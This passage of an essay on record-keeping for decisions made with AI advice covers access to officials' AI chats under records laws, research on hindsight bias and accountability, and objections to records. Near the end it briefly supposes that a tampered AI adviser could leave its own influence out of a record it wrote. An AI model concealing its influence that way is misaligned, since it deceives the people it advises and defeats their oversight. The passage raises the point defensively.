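The Trump administration is also contesting the law itself. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, but in May 2026 a federal judge ordered officials to follow it. A press release from CREW, one of the groups that brought the case, mentions text and Signal messages but not AI chats (*Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). The administration maintains that the papers belong to Trump (Johnson, 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*),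 and appeals judges pressed it hard on that argument in October (Hallas, 2026, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*).

### Public requests for officials' chats

Even if the White House keeps the chats, the public generally can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office. People can request other officials' chats much sooner, though these requests have had mixed results.

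In 2025, New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. It first requested his entire chat history, then narrowed the request to his official work after his department refused. Kyle had asked about business and podcasts, and for explanations of terms such as "quantum". The release showed what he asked, but not whether the answers affected any policy. A request about a policy still under development could fail, because British law lets departments withhold such material if the public interest favours secrecy.

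American practice varies by place. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, describes how journalists used Washington State's records law to get AI chats from two cities. They found that half of a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham sought money for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas transport department also released employees' chats.

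Other officials have refused to release their exchanges with AI. The federal housing department withheld the prompts and answers it had used to write policy, citing an exemption for internal deliberations, and Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats on similar grounds. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on how American disclosure laws apply to officials' chats with AI systems. Zansberg thinks these chats should generally count as public records when they concern public business. According to the summary of the article on Reason, poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege will probably limit access.

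The exemption for internal deliberations could cover much of a good decision record, since members' first views and dissent are part of deliberation. Members may write more honestly if those entries stay confidential for some years. A government could still disclose immediately that it used AI advice and which system gave it.

### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

A record also helps people judge a decision fairly after they know how it turned out. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Because of this hindsight bias, a director who was 60% sure of a refit in May may sincerely remember having doubted it all along.

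Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker could not have known what the result would be. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 by describing a doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation. Participants rated the decision more favourably when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the odds had been the same.

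Outcome bias also affects how leaders judge AI advisers. After Maduro's capture, people celebrated in the streets, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Suppose a leader thinks a chatbot's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. One correct answer raises the chance that its accuracy is 90% from 50% to only 60%.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, and to defend a choice they have already committed to. For a record to improve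 the decision, the checker therefore shouldn't reveal a preference, and the owner should learn about the check before opening the AI briefing, since a record written after the vote is likely to become a defence of it.

Judging people on their process can also make it easier for them to admit a mistake. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less additional money into a failing product than students who expected to be judged on the results.

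But it is sometimes better to judge results than process. In a ten-month tournament reported in 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did help forecasters share useful knowledge. The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, unlike most board decisions, but a board could still include a few forecasts, such as next year's sales, in each record and score them later.

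Two older experiments tested whether accountability reduces overreliance on automated advice. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by the same researchers and Susan Heers, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

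Some of those pilots also remembered warning signs that had not appeared, which supports writing the record when the decision is made. However, neither experiment tested a written record, and a record creates little accountability if nobody reads it.

### Objections to keeping records

Filling in records can become box-ticking. An owner under pressure can write "checked for bias" in five seconds, and a busy checker can approve it just as fast. A board can look for this by counting how often the "rejected" entry is empty. Suppose one AI briefing in ten contains an important error and a careful owner catches half of them. The chance of 50 records in a row with nothing rejected is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Such a run would suggest that either the AI system is better than the board assumed or the owners aren't checking carefully. Asking one owner a month to explain a record in person would help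 the board tell which. To limit the paperwork, the board can require the full record only for major decisions and a three-line version for the rest.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection, since courts can order companies to produce records and AI chats are not reliably privileged. If the ferry company's new ship proves a disaster, shareholders' lawyers will quote the finance director's dissent. But the same file shows that the board commissioned an inspection and questioned the AI advice. The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* could not show similar scrutiny of the price their chief executive proposed. So whether the record helps or hurts depends partly on how well the board decided. Keeping legal advice in a separate file reduces the risk.

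Some leaders may respond by writing less down. CREW reports that after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House counsel encouraged staff to summarise work-related text messages in memos or emails instead of saving them. A summary is much weaker evidence, because its author chooses what to include. An approved AI system that saves official chats automatically makes it harder to avoid leaving a record, since a leader would have to use another tool and break a rule. But it won't capture a conversation on someone else's phone, and it creates a larger store of chats that could leak.

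The record itself can become a target, because it shows which members had doubts, which documents changed their minds and which checks staff used. An adversary could use this to prepare the next attempt to influence the team. The team can limit the damage by giving most staff only the decision and its reasons, and keeping the prompts, first views and details of checks in a file that few people can open. The AI system that gave the advice should not write the record, because a tampered system could leave out its own influence.

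An adversary might also alter the record after the event. The ferry company's secretary could guard against this by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and giving it to the company's outside auditor on the day of the vote. If someone later deletes the surveyor's report from the record, the file will no longer match the auditor's code.
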